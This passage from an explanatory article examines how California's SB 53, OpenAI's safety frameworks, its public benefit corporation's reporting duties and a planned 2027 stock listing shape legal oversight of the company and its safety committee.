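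SB 53 does not depend on OpenAI's nonprofit structure and applies to its competitors too. An attorney general who uses it has to show that the developer broke a rule, without proving what the directors were thinking. But each developer writes much of the framework that the law enforces.

In February 2026, days after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had treated the model as its first to reach the High level in cybersecurity. The group argued that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

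OpenAI denied violating the law. It argued that the framework required those safeguards only for models that had High cybersecurity capability and could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could do the latter. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute was partly about the meaning of a rule OpenAI had written, and the company benefited from the ambiguity. In September, Not For Private Gain still listed the episode among its doubts about whether OpenAI was following the framework.

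OpenAI can now argue that SB 53 requires it to follow only its weaker Frontier Governance Framework, so that a breach of the Preparedness Framework does not by itself violate the law. Some of OpenAI's strictest promises, such as stopping development at the Critical level, would then not be enforceable under SB 53.

Bonta's two claims in November did not include one under SB 53, though he could in principle rely on it as part of the unfair competition claim. That claim may also let him act on breaches of the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI told the public that it followed the framework when it did not, the state can argue that the statement was misleading, whether or not SB 53 makes the framework binding.

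OpenAI could also choose to give the committee's authority legal backing. If its Frontier Governance Framework said that no model above a certain level may launch without the committee's approval, skipping that approval would break SB 53 as well as a private contract. A $1 million penalty would be less than a millionth of OpenAI's value, so the publicity and the lawsuit would probably worry management more than the fine. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself asked Governor Gavin Newsom to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website where critics graded the company a year after the memorandum.

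### The PBC's first annual report

The annual report is one of the easiest conditions for outsiders to check. Not For Private Gain expected the first one soon after 28 October 2026, the anniversary of the recapitalization. The PBC does not appear to have published it by early December.

OpenAI may not be late with its first report, because the memorandum requires reports "at least annually" without saying when the first is due. The company could argue that it needs time after its first year ends to report on it, just as companies take time to prepare their annual accounts. That argument will weaken if the report has not appeared by spring.

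The requirement still goes further than Delaware's default rule, under which a public benefit corporation has to report to its stockholders only every two years and need not make the report public. Its weakness is the report's contents, because a public benefit corporation's board, as the Fletcher School notes, decides what to report about the good and harm the company does. Under the California memorandum, the report must show "progress toward its mission", and OpenAI could probably satisfy that with material on medical research and free access to ChatGPT, without mentioning the committee.

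Not For Private Gain asked for the report to be much more specific, with the committee's record of delays and an account of how managers told the committee about safety incidents. To let readers compare the committee's resources from year to year, it also asked for figures on the money and staff the committee receives, which would be useful even if they were zero.

There is no official report, so critics have written their own. *OpenAI Report Card* found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly. The memorandum's wording is weaker, and the state would struggle to prove a breach of this condition if the Foundation never asked the PBC for analysts. The deal Bonta made permits some of the conduct that critics dislike, and a court could not add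 terms he had not negotiated.

### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI filed paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026 and now plans to list in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. Its private fundraising had become more difficult, and it had raised less than half of the $30 billion it originally wanted, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That difficulty adds to the pressure to offer investors a narrower approval right.

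A listing alone would not end the Foundation's control. Many listed companies have a special class of stock that lets founders choose the directors, and Class N shares could let the Foundation, a charity, do the same.

Investors sometimes ask for special voting rights to expire after a fixed number of years. The PBC would need the Foundation's written approval to put such a limit on the Class N shares, and the Foundation would have to give California 21 days' notice before consenting. Attorney General Rob Bonta could use that time to hire experts and go to court if necessary. He would not have the same notice period to examine a change that narrowed the committee's contract without altering the shares.

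The Foundation could also give up its Class N shares. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's power over the PBC's directors depends on those shares, but the committee's powers do not. On paper, the committee could therefore still halt a release even if the Foundation no longer chose the directors. Its position would be much weaker, though, because if the directors defied it, the Foundation could sue but could no longer dismiss them.

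Stock exchange rules would do little to make the PBC's board more independent. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq normally require a majority of independent directors, but they exempt companies in which one shareholder has more than half the votes for directors. The Foundation's shares would probably qualify the PBC for that exemption. The memorandum would still require an independent majority.

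If OpenAI lists its shares, the approval contract might become public for the first time, because US securities rules generally require a company to publish important contracts with its large shareholders, and the Foundation is one. Companies can black out some commercially sensitive passages. OpenAI can keep a draft filing confidential while regulators review it, but must publish it at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Outsiders might then learn whether the PBC must wait for the committee's approval or may launch unless the committee objects.

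The company would also have to disclose significant dealings with its directors. *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum, when Altman and D'Angelo both personally held Cerebras shares. D'Angelo probably sits on the safety committee, and a supplier of computing power such as Cerebras has an interest in how fast OpenAI trains and releases models. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's business dealings before the listing.

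A public listing would expand the group of people who could sue OpenAI. If the company falsely told investors that the committee reviewed every major model, shareholders who lost money could bring a securities case, and so could the Securities and Exchange Commission. These cases would protect investors rather than the mission, but they would give OpenAI a financial reason to describe the committee's role accurately.

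A stock market listing would also make it far cheaper to sue over the PBC's public purpose. Delaware's statute requires plaintiffs to own at least 2 percent of the shares, which would cost about $25 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the company is listed, they need only $2 million worth of shares, if that is less. A group of charities could afford that and then sue over how the directors balanced profit against the mission. They might also try to enforce the mission-only rule, though a court would have to decide whether the statute lets them.
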